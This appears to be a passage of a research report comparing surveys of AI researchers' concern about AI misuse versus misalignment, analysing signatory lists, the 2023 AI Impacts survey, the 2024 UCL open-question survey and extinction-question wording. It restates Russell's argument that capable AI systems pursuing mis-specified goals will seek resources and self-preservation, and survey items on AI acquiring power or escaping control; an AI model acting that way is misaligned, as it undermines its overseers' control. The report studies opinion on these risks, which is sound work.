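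None of these percentages measures expert opinion. Most voters and undergraduates are not AI experts. The people at the talk had chosen to attend an event about human extinction, and the ten who rated their knowledge as "expert level" were rating how much they had already heard about the arguments for existential risk, so they were not necessarily AI researchers. The public's answers also can't be adjusted to estimate what experts would say because, as Kestin and Soares note, knowing the technical problems could make AI researchers more worried than the public, while their choice of career and their confidence that alignment is solvable could make them less worried.

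Unlike the original list, the polls show what share of the people asked agreed. But they don't measure the gap between agreement on misuse and agreement on misalignment, even among voters, because they included no matching sentence about misuse. A better test would randomly assign half of a group of experts to a sentence about extinction from people misusing AI, and the other half to one about extinction from AI that escapes human control. The sentences would match in wording and severity, so the percentages who agreed could be compared. Asking every expert about both, in random order, would also let researchers compare each expert's two answers.

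### What a list can establish

A list of signatories can't show how common a view is, but a few well-informed names are enough to refute the claim that no serious expert holds it. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists according to the Center for AI Safety, signed the extinction statement, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Concern about extinction is therefore not limited to people who don't understand the technology.

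The misuse lists can also show concern among leading experts. David Baker and Frances Arnold, who both won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, signed the protein-design pledge. Baker won his for computational protein design, so even people who develop these tools take possible misuse seriously enough to make promises about it.

How much readers can learn from the names depends on how the organizers collected them. The Center for AI Safety verified its signatories by email or personal contact. On the site that hosts the deepfake letter, a name appears as soon as someone signs, and other signers then help to check whether that person is real and notable. Checks like these can catch fake signatures, but a verified signer may be an actor rather than an AI expert. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous on the public list. Readers can know that these people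 said they worked for AI companies, but not what they worked on. Their employment matters if company staff see the risks differently from other experts.

Names, unlike totals, also make it possible to follow one person across several lists. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed both the extinction statement and the protein-design pledge. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then at Meta and is well known for dismissing warnings about extinction, did not sign the extinction statement but appears on the pledge's separate list of supporters. He therefore fits the popular picture of an expert who takes misuse seriously and doubts that AI will escape human control. The lists don't show how many experts resemble either man.

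## What did AI researchers say in 2023 when both kinds of concern were on one list?

Unlike an open letter, a survey also counts people who are not worried. The survey that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 has another advantage, which is that the same people rated misuse and misalignment from one list on the same scale. The scenarios differ in severity, and this is the only reason the comparison is not a matched one.

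### Who answered, and when

Grace's organization, AI Impacts, is a research group in Berkeley, California. Its staff and several academics collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five major AI conferences or in one leading journal. They emailed those whose addresses they could find and offered $50 for answering. Of the people with working addresses, 15% (2,778) answered. To keep the survey short, the survey team gave each person a random selection of the questions, so only 1,345 people rated the list of concerns.

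The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the peer-reviewed article in October 2025, but researchers answered the survey two years earlier, less than a year after ChatGPT launched. Opinions in this field can change quickly. In the survey's 2022 round, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A little over a year later, the date was 2047. Views on which dangers deserve concern may have shifted just as much since then. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group ran the survey again in 2024, so the shares below describe views in 2023, not the most recent results.

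Respondents were experts in building AI systems but mostly had not studied how those systems might affect society. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. One commenter on AI Impacts' forum summary of the results argued that the answers were mainly intuitive reactions. The commenter took them to show that researchers were especially worried about misinformation, not very worried about people's lives losing meaning, and "more ambivalent" about loss of control.

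### The eleven scenarios

Respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, choosing from no concern, a little, substantial or extreme. The table follows the order of Grace and colleagues' chart, from the largest share of "extreme" answers to the smallest. The last column gives the endorsement share, which is the share of respondents who answered "substantial" or "extreme". Grace and colleagues did not sort the scenarios into categories, so the third column applies the definitions of misuse, misalignment and the other categories given earlier.

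| Order | Scenario | Category | Endorsement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | Mostly misuse, partly structural | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends | Misuse, present harm or misalignment | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | Misuse and structural | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality by favoring certain individuals | Structural | 71% |
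| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | Misuse | 73% |
| 6 | Bias in AI makes unjust situations worse, for example in hiring | Present harm | 33–71% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe | Misalignment | 33–71% |
| 8 | People interact less with each other because they spend more time with AI | Structural | 33–71% |
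| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | Structural | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | Misalignment and loss of control | 33–71% |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives | Structural | 33–71% |

This section uses ranges because the article gives exact shares for only six scenarios. The two about misalignment are not among them and appear only as bars in the chart. Readers can compute the exact shares from the anonymized answers that Grace and colleagues have posted online, but the published statements already narrow the possible values considerably.

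AI Impacts reported that at least a third of respondents considered each scenario worthy of substantial or extreme concern. For scenarios outside the published top five, the share was at most 71%, because a higher share would have displaced inequality from that list.

One more statement helps. In the preprint of January 2024, Grace and colleagues wrote that more than half of respondents were concerned about *six* scenarios. The top five account for five of these, so only one of the others can have passed 50%. At most one of the two misalignment scenarios therefore worried a majority. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gave the number as seven, probably because it counted the "other" box, in which respondents could add a scenario of their own. Only 115 people used that box, and 75% of them called their own addition a substantial or extreme concern.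 (It would be odd to write in a danger and then tick "no concern".)

### What the most endorsed items are about

Of the five scenarios with the highest shares, only the one about dangerous groups is purely about misuse, so the top of the table does not show agreement about misuse specifically.

The deepfake item comes close to describing only misuse. Somebody who fakes a politician's voice is misusing AI, but the item is worded only in terms of AI making false information easy to spread, and people also spread false information that they believe. A respondent could also choose "extreme" because they worry about a society where nobody trusts recordings, which is a structural risk.

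The item about manipulating public opinion is harder to classify because it mentions no human actor. One respondent may picture a government's propaganda bots, another a recommendation algorithm that shifts people's politics as a side effect of keeping them on a website, and a third a system that manipulates people in pursuit of its own goals. The 79% could therefore include some people worried about misalignment, in which case counting them all as worried about misuse would overstate the gap.

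Inequality was a concern for 71% of the researchers, almost the same share as for dangerous groups having powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The researchers were therefore about as ready to endorse a purely structural risk, which requires no one to intend harm, as a purely deliberate one.

According to the popular summary, experts also agree about the harm AI already does. Bias is the only scenario on the list that is clearly a present harm, and it didn't make the top five. Its share may well have been a majority, but it was no higher than 71%. This is weak evidence against the summary, because the question was about the next thirty years, not whether biased systems do harm today. A researcher might accept that biased systems do harm now and expect engineers to fix the problem.

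### The gap, computed three ways

The widest gap is between concern about false information, at 86%, and concern about a misaligned AI system causing a catastrophe. If the second figure is *m*%, the gap is 86 − *m* percentage points. Concern about dangerous groups, at 73%, is a closer match in severity, which makes the gap 73 − *m* points. Both gaps depend on whether the misaligned catastrophe was the sixth scenario to pass 50%.

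| Comparison | If *m* is above 50% | If *m* is 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| False information minus misaligned catastrophe | 15 to 36 points | 36 to 53 points |
| Dangerous groups minus misaligned catastrophe | 2 to 23 points | 23 to 40 points |

Bias is perhaps more likely to be in sixth place, since it is just above the misaligned catastrophe in the chart. If so, the right-hand column applies. But the chart is ordered by "extreme" answers, and ranking by the combined share could give a different order.

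Replacing deepfakes with dangerous groups narrows the gap by 13 points, whatever *m* is. That's a large effect for a choice that a writer summarizing the survey might make without thinking. At one end of the range, it would remove nearly the whole gap, reducing it from 15 points to 2. With 1,345 respondents, the usual margin of error on a share of 73% is a little over 2 points either way, so chance could explain a gap of 2 points but not one of 15.

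The third way is to count only the people who answered "extreme". Grace and colleagues don't state those shares, but the chart gives their order. False information comes first, dangerous groups fifth and the misaligned catastrophe seventh, so misuse still comes out ahead in both comparisons. How far ahead is another matter. For any pair of scenarios,

gap for "substantial" or "extreme" = gap for "extreme" + difference between the two "substantial" shares

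Suppose, for illustration, that 40% called false information an extreme concern and 46% called it a substantial one, while 25% and 20% said the same of the misaligned catastrophe. The gap would be 41 points at the usual cut-off, which counts both answers, and 15 points at the stricter one, which counts only "extreme". Most of the 41-point gap would come from people who think false information deserves substantial but not extreme concern. With other invented numbers, the gap could stay the same or grow at the stricter cut-off.

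The cut-off changed the order of some of the real results. Concern about dangerous groups ties for third place on the combined share but falls to fifth, behind inequality, when only "extreme" answers are counted.

The missing percentage matters much less for the chance that two random respondents agree. That chance is 76% for false information, such as deepfakes, and 61% for dangerous groups. For the misaligned catastrophe it is between 50% and 59%, because every share from 33% to 71% gives a value in that range, and the same holds for the other misalignment scenario. The survey therefore supports the claim that AI researchers were split on misalignment, whatever the exact shares are. They agreed more about deepfakes than about misalignment by 17 to 26 percentage points, but more about misuse that could kill large numbers of people by only 2 to 11 points.

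The researchers were also split on risks unrelated to misalignment. For example, 47% were concerned that automation will leave most people economically powerless, so two randomly chosen respondents would agree on this only about half the time.

A gap between two shares also does not show how many people hold each combination of views. It equals the share concerned only about misuse minus the share concerned only about misalignment. A gap of 20 points could mean that 20% worry only about misuse and nobody worries only about misalignment, or that 45% worry only about misuse and 25% only about misalignment. In the second case, the field would contain two large groups with different fears. The totals cannot distinguish these cases, but the individual answers could, because the same people rated every scenario.

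### Why the closest pair is still uneven

The items on dangerous groups and a misaligned catastrophe are the closest match on the list, but they describe different stages of a disaster. In the first, AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, whether or not anyone uses them. The second includes the catastrophe itself, so a system must become powerful, have the wrong goals and then do enormous damage.

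A fairer counterpart would be a scenario in which a dangerous group uses AI to engineer a virus and causes a catastrophe with it. That is worse than just making the virus but less likely, so the share of researchers concerned about it could be higher or lower than 73%.

The items also differ in how much AI would have to improve for them to happen. Deepfakes, automated surveillance and biased hiring tools all existed in 2023, while both misalignment scenarios involve AI systems that are, or become, very powerful. The question covered the thirty years to 2053, and respondents disagreed about whether such systems would exist by then. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of beating people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. Someone who expected very powerful AI in 2080 could answer "no concern" for both misalignment scenarios and still believe that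 they would be disastrous once such AI existed.

The list therefore doesn't show why misalignment ranked low. Researchers may have doubted that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals, or they may have discounted anything that depends on much more capable AI. The two scenarios about near-full automation give the second explanation some support, because they also depend on such AI and came ninth and eleventh in the chart, though neither involves misaligned goals. To tell the explanations apart, the survey would have needed a misuse scenario that depends on much more capable AI, such as a dictator who uses superhuman AI to make his rule permanent, or a misalignment scenario that doesn't, such as a 2023 chatbot that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

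The two economic scenarios suggest how much this could matter. Both are structural risks, and the same people rated them on the same scale, yet 71% were concerned about worsening inequality and only 47% about most people becoming economically powerless. The second scenario is more extreme and needs more advanced AI. If those two differences can produce a 24-point gap between economic risks, they could also explain much, and possibly all, of the gap in concern between the dangerous-groups scenario and the misaligned catastrophe.

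Grace and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare their 47% with public opinion polls. In a YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68% were concerned about mass unemployment. In a Gallup poll, 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. They think part of the difference may come from how severe each question sounds, since people consider more extreme scenarios less likely. The polls only partly fit this explanation, because "mass unemployment" sounds worse than the replacement of jobs and drew more concern. The poll respondents were also voters and citizens, not AI researchers. The comparison between the two economic scenarios is better evidence, because the respondents were the same.

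### What "concern" measures

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that "concern" can reflect likelihood, severity or both. A high share for deepfakes and a low share for misalignment may therefore be based on different criteria.

A researcher might think that AI-made disinformation is 95% likely to do 10 units of harm and that a misaligned AI is 2% likely to do 1,000 units. The expected harm is then 9.5 units for disinformation and 20 for misalignment. This researcher would report more concern about misalignment if they took "concern" to mean expected harm, but far more about disinformation if they took it to mean how likely the harm is. Two experts with these same beliefs could therefore give opposite answers, which the survey would record as a disagreement.

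The chart offers some support for both readings. Engineered viruses could kill far more people than rising inequality is likely to, but inequality drew more "extreme" answers, which suggests that many respondents were thinking about likelihood. Of the two misalignment scenarios, however, the one that ends in catastrophe came seventh, while the one in which AI systems only reduce the role of humans in decisions came tenth. The catastrophe is unlikely to be the more probable of the two, so its higher rank presumably reflects how bad it sounds.

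Asking for probabilities can avoid the ambiguity. Respondents answered such questions about extinction, but the survey included no comparable question about a catastrophe caused by misuse.

### Russell's genie

The survey also asked about misalignment as a research problem. Respondents read an argument by Stuart Russell, the textbook author who signed the extinction statement, and then judged the problem it describes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page of detailed results, reproduces Russell's argument.

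Russell worries about systems that are very good at making decisions, whether or not they are conscious. He starts from two premises. First, the goal that people give a system may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. He adds that if a system's goal covers only *k* of the *n* variables in a situation, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those. He compares this to the stories of the genie and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

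For example, an AI might run a factory with the goal of maximizing output at the lowest cost. The goal doesn't include the temperature of the nearby river. If dumping hot water there makes production slightly cheaper, the AI will keep doing it however many fish die, even though it has no hostility toward them.

Of the 1,322 people who judged whether the argument points at an important problem, 13% said it was among the most important problems in the field, 41% very important, 32% moderately important, and 9% not important. The other 5% said it was not a real problem.

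The headline figure of 54%, which suggests an even split, combines the top two answers, and other groupings give very different results. Only 13% put the problem of misaligned goals in the top category. Including "moderately important" raises the share to 86%, which happens to equal the share concerned about false information. Respondents disagreed about how important the problem is, but 95% did not dismiss it as unreal, so two chosen at random would agree about 90% of the time that it is at least a real problem.

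These percentages can't be subtracted from the ones for misuse, because they use a different scale and measure importance to the field rather than danger to the public. Respondents had also just read a well-known researcher's case for taking misalignment seriously, which may have raised the figures. They read no similar case about bioweapons or deepfakes.

The researchers gave the problem less weight as a current priority. Asked how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, 31% said more or much more valuable, 39% said equally valuable, and 30% said less or much less valuable. A researcher might consider the problem very important but not prioritize it now, either because they expect it to become pressing only when systems are much more capable or because they think nobody can make much progress yet. The answers on difficulty fit the second reason, since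 57% called the problem harder or much harder than others in AI and only 13% called it easier. But the survey didn't ask people to explain their answers.

Earlier surveys included the Russell question but not the list of eleven scenarios. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated the problem as more important and more difficult than respondents did in 2016.

Respondents were more skeptical of other people's concerns. When asked how far concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of the 671 people who answered said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The question covered all future risks at once, so this result doesn't show that they rejected fears about runaway AI in particular. Someone thinking of panicky headlines about deepfakes could have given the same answer.

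About 650 respondents rated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Grace and colleagues report that 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought the same about systems frequently behaving in ways that surprise humans. This is close to the part of Russell's argument about neglected variables, but it isn't the same as expecting misalignment, because an unexpected solution can be a clever one.

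Respondents considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely trait, and it was the only one for which the median answer was below an even chance. It resembles Russell's second premise, that a capable system will try to acquire resources, and Grace and colleagues note that it is central to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger. They found no consensus even on this trait.

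## Why did a survey of 4,000 researchers find only 3% most worried about existential risk?

The 2023 survey let people express concern about all eleven scenarios at once. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk, such as human extinction, while 11% mentioned malicious use. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) call this a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

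Most of these researchers were evidently more worried about something else. But the figure is also low because respondents could name only one worry, and because the coders split worries about runaway AI among several categories.

### Who answered, and how the team sorted the answers

The UCL team found its respondents through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. It collected 43,325 AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024, which had 165,226 authors, and emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team sent two reminders and offered no payment. Of the 7,595 people who started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses.

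The respondents were a broader group than the conference authors surveyed by Grace and colleagues, and included scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three quarters said their job "mostly" involves AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organizations, and 71% had a PhD. Those who gave a country named 92, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The survey was available only in English.

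*Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reported the first results and emphasized that researchers "do not speak with one voice". Responses to the survey's open question support this. Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 answered it, and the team sorted their answers by hand after topic-modeling software proved unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 codes. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and gave each answer up to three. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how often a second coder, working alone, would have chosen the same codes.

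The table lists all the codes except "uncategorized", with the percentage of answers that received each. The grouping is not the UCL team's.

| Group | Codes and shares (%) |
|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | malicious use 10.6; manipulation 1.9; fraud 0.9 |
| Deliberate or not | misuse 9.9; misinformation 8.8; security 1.2 |
| Careless use | overuse 3.3; uncritical use 3.0; irresponsibility 3.0; specific applications 0.7 |
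| Control and advanced AI | alignment and control 4.0; existential risk 3.4; advanced AI 2.0; human in the loop 1.9; safety 1.6; disempowerment 1.0 |
| Faults in systems and data | bias 4.5; privacy 4.0; performance 4.0; black box 3.8; training data 1.1; transparency 0.6; data contamination 0.3 |
| Work, society and environment | impact on jobs 7.1; general societal impacts 5.2; inequality 3.8; deskilling 2.3; energy and resources 1.4; environment 1.3; slop 1.1; creativity 1.0; indistinguishability 0.7 |
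| Power and governance | regulation 4.0; power concentration 3.9; profit-driven 3.2; tech companies 2.1; speed 1.6; geopolitics 0.2; participation 0.1 |
| Misunderstandings and research | public understanding of AI 5.4; hype 5.1; expert understanding 1.6; slowing progress 1.0; AI research ecosystem 0.9; costs 0.6; anthropomorphization 0.5 |
| Other | ethics 2.4; general concerns 1.7; no meaningful answer 1.5; nothing 1.4 |

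The shares add up to about 137%, so many people named more than one thing despite the wording of the question. Since no answer has more than three codes, at least 18% of the answers must have two or three. The 3.4% (about 126 people) is therefore the share who *mentioned* existential risk, and some of them may have mentioned it second, in a sentence about something else.

The table doesn't show much agreement about misuse either. Only 11% of respondents were most worried about malicious use, compared with 3% for existential risk. Two respondents picked at random would share a code at most about 7% of the time (the sum of the squared shares). Bias, a present harm, came up in 4.5% of answers, one point more than existential risk. Women were twice as likely as men to mention bias (8% against 4%).

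### "Misuse" and "malicious use"

O'Donovan and colleagues define malicious use as intentional use for harm by members of the public or criminals, which is close to what this report has meant by *misuse* so far. They reserve "misuse" for "incorrect or inappropriate use of AI". That would cover a well-meaning doctor who relies on a chatbot for a diagnosis it can't make.

The answers don't divide neatly between misuse and malicious use. The team's example of misuse is a respondent who called AI "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". "The wrong hands" sounds like criminals, so another coder could easily have filed this under malicious use. The example of malicious use has a similar problem, since it names armed forces and profit-hungry corporations rather than criminals or members of the public.

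In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes the subjective judgment required of the survey's main coder. The answers were hard to classify because few respondents who worried about misuse gave a specific case, which left it unclear who they thought would do what, and whether on purpose. Nobody can recover what a respondent meant from a five-word answer, so the 9.9% includes both deliberate harm and accidents, in unknown proportions.

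Loss of control had a code separate from existential risk, but worries about it could fall under several codes. "Alignment and control" covers whether AI follows human values and stays under human control. The example for "existential risk" is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", which is also a loss of control. One respondent's fear of "widespread delegation of important decision-making" to algorithms was coded as "human in the loop", although it resembles the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe. "Disempowerment" included the loss of human agency through automation. AI autonomy had no separate code.

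### What merging the codes does to the gap

Any single number for the gap depends on which codes count as misuse and which as misalignment. All the rows below use the same 3,718 answers.

| Counted as misuse | Counted as misalignment | Shares | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Existential risk | 10.6% and 3.4% | 7.2 |
| Malicious use | Existential risk; alignment and control | 10.6% and 7.4% | 3.2 |
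| Malicious use; manipulation; fraud | Existential risk; alignment and control | 13.4% and 7.4% | 6.0 |
| The same three and misuse | Existential risk; alignment and control | 23.3% and 7.4% | 15.9 |
| The same four and misinformation | Existential risk | 32.1% and 3.4% | 28.7 |
| Malicious use | All six codes on control and advanced AI | 10.6% and 13.9% | −3.3 |

The last two rows are deliberately lopsided, though a writer could produce either number without misquoting any figure. The first of them merges everything on the misuse side and nothing on the misalignment side, and the second does the reverse. The second also stretches the idea of misalignment, since one answer under "advanced AI" read only "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

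The third and fourth rows are the most defensible because they apply the same rule to both sides. They differ in how they treat the vague "misuse" code. The gap is about 6 points if everyone given that code meant accidents, and about 16 if everyone meant deliberate harm.

These sums are slightly too high, because an answer with two codes from one group counts twice. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The separate shares add up to 26.8%, so double counting adds only about 2 points for that group. It may add more for existential risk and alignment, since people can easily mention both in one sentence. If every answer about existential risk also received the alignment code, their combined share would be 4.0% instead of 7.4%, and the 6-point gap would grow to 9.4 points.

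Splitting the worries into fifty codes also affects the ranking. Karanam points out that existential risk did not make the top ten. It came sixteenth, but with so many codes the average share is only 2.7%, so existential risk was mentioned more often than the average worry. Merged with alignment and control, it could come as high as fourth, just ahead of jobs. Karanam grants that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

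### How 60% can be concerned while 3% say so

Respondents also had to choose one risk, and recoding their answers can't fix that problem. For example, 100 researchers might score three risks from 0 to 10, where 6 or more means the risk deserves substantial concern, and then name the one that worries them most.

| Risk | Score it 6 or more | Name it first |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with AI | 85 | 50 |
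| Disinformation | 80 | 47 |
| Runaway AI | 60 | 3 |

Sixty of them take runaway AI seriously, but 57 of those rate it 7 and rate fraud or disinformation 8, so they name fraud or disinformation as their biggest worry. The gap between fraud and runaway AI is 25 percentage points when the researchers rate each risk and 47 when they pick only one.

Suppose those 57 decided that runaway AI is nonsense and scored it 0 instead. The last column would stay the same. A first-worry question therefore can't distinguish a field in which most people are concerned about a risk from one in which hardly anyone is. It gives only a lower limit on the endorsement share, as a list of signatories does. In the UCL survey, 1.4% of answers were that nothing about AI was worrying. If we assume that people who name a worry are substantially concerned about it, the share of respondents concerned about existential risk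 could be anything from 3.4% to 98.6%.

Real answers from the same survey show the effect. Respondents could also tick as many harms as they liked from a list taken from a survey of the British public. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation, 65% the use of data without consent, and 59% cybercrime. But misinformation came up in 8.8% of the open-ended answers, and privacy and training data together in at most 5.1%.

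About one in twenty researchers put consent first among their concerns, but in another question more than 65% said that AI companies should face some constraint on the text and images they train on, such as having to ask permission or let creators opt out. Existential risk could also be a concern that many researchers share but few put first, although these figures don't establish that it is.

Other surveys suggest that at least some of this hidden concern exists. In the 2023 ratings by AI Impacts, at least a third of respondents were concerned about each misalignment scenario. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though these don't have to involve misalignment. 42% also agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered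 both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, presumably with a catastrophe other than misalignment in mind.

The open question is useful for measuring priority, mixed with salience, or how readily something comes to mind. If a government asked AI researchers which problem to tackle first, they would name misuse, false information and jobs much more often than extinction. Saeri and colleagues let each person name three worries, which allowed for second and third choices, but people still had to choose among their worries.

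Karanam's article claims more than the data support. Its full title asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers, "Our survey suggests not". The paper's abstract makes the narrower claim that only 3% "prioritise" existential risks, which is fair except for the answers that were given several codes.

### The case for asking an open question

O'Donovan and colleagues gave respondents a blank box because they distrust surveys that ask experts for forecasts. They object that Grace and colleagues treated researchers as having privileged access to the future and asked them for the probability of human extinction. Even respondents who had never thought about extinction had to give a number. O'Donovan and colleagues think such questions hide the diversity and uncertainty that are normal in science, and leave no room for people to describe a risk in other terms.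 The blank box let respondents decide for themselves what counted as a worry.

The survey team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and not as a potential superintelligence. On this view, what matters is who deploys AI systems and what harm results. One respondent, whose answer the team uses as its example of malicious use, expressed almost the same view, writing, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". This answer explicitly rejects the worry about superintelligence, whereas a one-word answer such as "fraud" does not. Another 5.1% of answers mentioned hype, and the team's example complains about people who treat AI as an evil out of a science-fiction movie.

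The best evidence that doubts about AGI help explain the low figure comes from a question about whether AGI is inevitable. Among respondents who thought it was, 5% raised what the paper calls "existential risk/alignment", compared with 1% of those who did not. But the great majority of those who thought AGI was inevitable still wrote about something else, so doubts about AGI can't be the whole explanation.

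Answers to the same question also cast doubt on the "normal technology" conclusion, since 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI or give a date, so a respondent could have meant something modest in the year 2100. Still, if half the field expects AGI, it isn't clear that the field has settled on seeing AI as just another technology. People can expect AI to become very strange eventually and still worry about fake videos for now.

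Open questions also influence the answers people give. The wording "What one thing" limits people to their first choice, and may favor harms that have already been in the news over ones that take a paragraph to explain. The ready-made list of harms was in the same block of the survey, and anyone who saw it before writing had just read about disinformation and cybercrime.

Grace replied to the charge that the 2023 survey pushed people toward extreme outcomes. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. Grace also defends asking researchers for guesses, arguing that if people assume nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, even unreliable probabilities can show that this is false. Grace adds that every decision to rush or restrain a technology already depends on a guess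 about the future, even if nobody writes down the odds.

The two sides disagree less about researchers' priorities than this exchange suggests. Grace says AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction, and the UCL team found roughly the same. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and worries most about disinformation would fit both surveys.

### Criticism of the survey, and what has happened since

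Grace's published criticism is about how the UCL team found its respondents and has little to do with the open question. After the first UCL report came out, Grace objected that only 4% of those invited had responded, compared with 15% in the 2023 survey, and that the team reported no effort to measure or reduce non-response bias. Grace also objected that the team had not clearly explained how it chose whom to survey and had apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

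The 2026 paper cites this criticism in a footnote as "an interesting response" but doesn't respond to it point by point. It explains the sampling, which addresses the complaint about transparency. It also gives a response rate of 7.6%, nearly double Grace's figure. Both figures are correct, because the higher one counts everyone who started the survey and the lower one counts the 4,260 whose answers the team used. Counting those who finished gives 5.3%. In the 2023 survey, 14% reached the last question, so the UCL rate is about half that or less by any of these counts.

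O'Donovan and colleagues kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form, but they don't break down the 1,058 completed surveys they excluded. They acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but they report no comparison with those who ignored the email. The 3% could be too low if researchers tired of talk about extinction were especially keen to respond, or too high if those most worried about it were.

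The answers are also two and a half years old. Tech Brew noted that they predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey from the same year under a headline that calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so even in 2024 how worried researchers seemed depended a good deal on the question.

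Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is compatible with the 2024 finding that 87% of the UCL respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, because a researcher could think the benefits are larger and still want a slowdown. Researchers could also want one because of cyberattacks or lost jobs, so someone would have to ask the open-ended question again to find out whether more than 3% would now put existential risk first.

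## How much do answers about AI catastrophe change with the wording?

When a survey asks researchers for the probability of human extinction, they have to accept its wording, whereas an open-ended question lets them describe their worries in their own words. To find out how much the wording mattered, AI Impacts wrote three versions of the extinction question for its 2023 survey and gave each respondent one at random.

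### Three versions of the extinction question

Each version concerned the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the versions differed only in the cause and the time period. The table gives the results from Grace and colleagues.

| Version | Wording of the cause | Period | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
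| Any cause | "Future AI advances" | No limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | No limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100 years | "Future AI advances" | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

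At one point, the article describes the last column as the share who gave *more than* 10%. That can't be right for the control version, because its median is 10%, so at most half of the group can have given more.

The 100-year answers are lower than the any-cause answers, as they should be, because the any-cause question also covers later disasters. Judging by the means, respondents expected almost 90% of the risk to fall within the next 100 years. The control answers are harder to explain.

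### A part that exceeds the whole

The control version describes some of the outcomes that the any-cause version covers. If people can't control an AI system and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused human extinction. But AI could also cause extinction without escaping anyone's control, for example if terrorists used an obedient system to engineer a pandemic. For anyone with consistent beliefs,

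P(any cause) = P(inability to control) + P(other causes only)

The last term can't be negative, but putting in the two means gives 16.2 − 19.4, or −3.2 percentage points.

The same thing happened in 2022, when the medians were also 5% and 10%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that different people answered the two versions, so no one person necessarily gave contradictory answers. Still, random assignment should produce groups with similar views, so their averages shouldn't contradict each other by much more than chance allows.

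We can test this for the shares who gave at least 10%. In the two groups combined, that share was about 48.3%, which gives

z = (0.51 − 0.47) / √(0.483 × 0.517 × (1/1,321 + 1/661)) ≈ 1.7

If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. The published shares are rounded, so the correct figure could be anywhere from 4% to 10%. On this test alone, the anomaly could easily be luck.

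The means are stronger evidence because they depend on the size of every answer, not just whether it is above or below 10%. With standard deviations of 23 and 26 points, the 3.2-point difference is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 means were in the same order, at 15.7% for any cause and 20.5% for control, though they came from only 149 and 162 people. Chance is therefore not a good explanation for the whole pattern.

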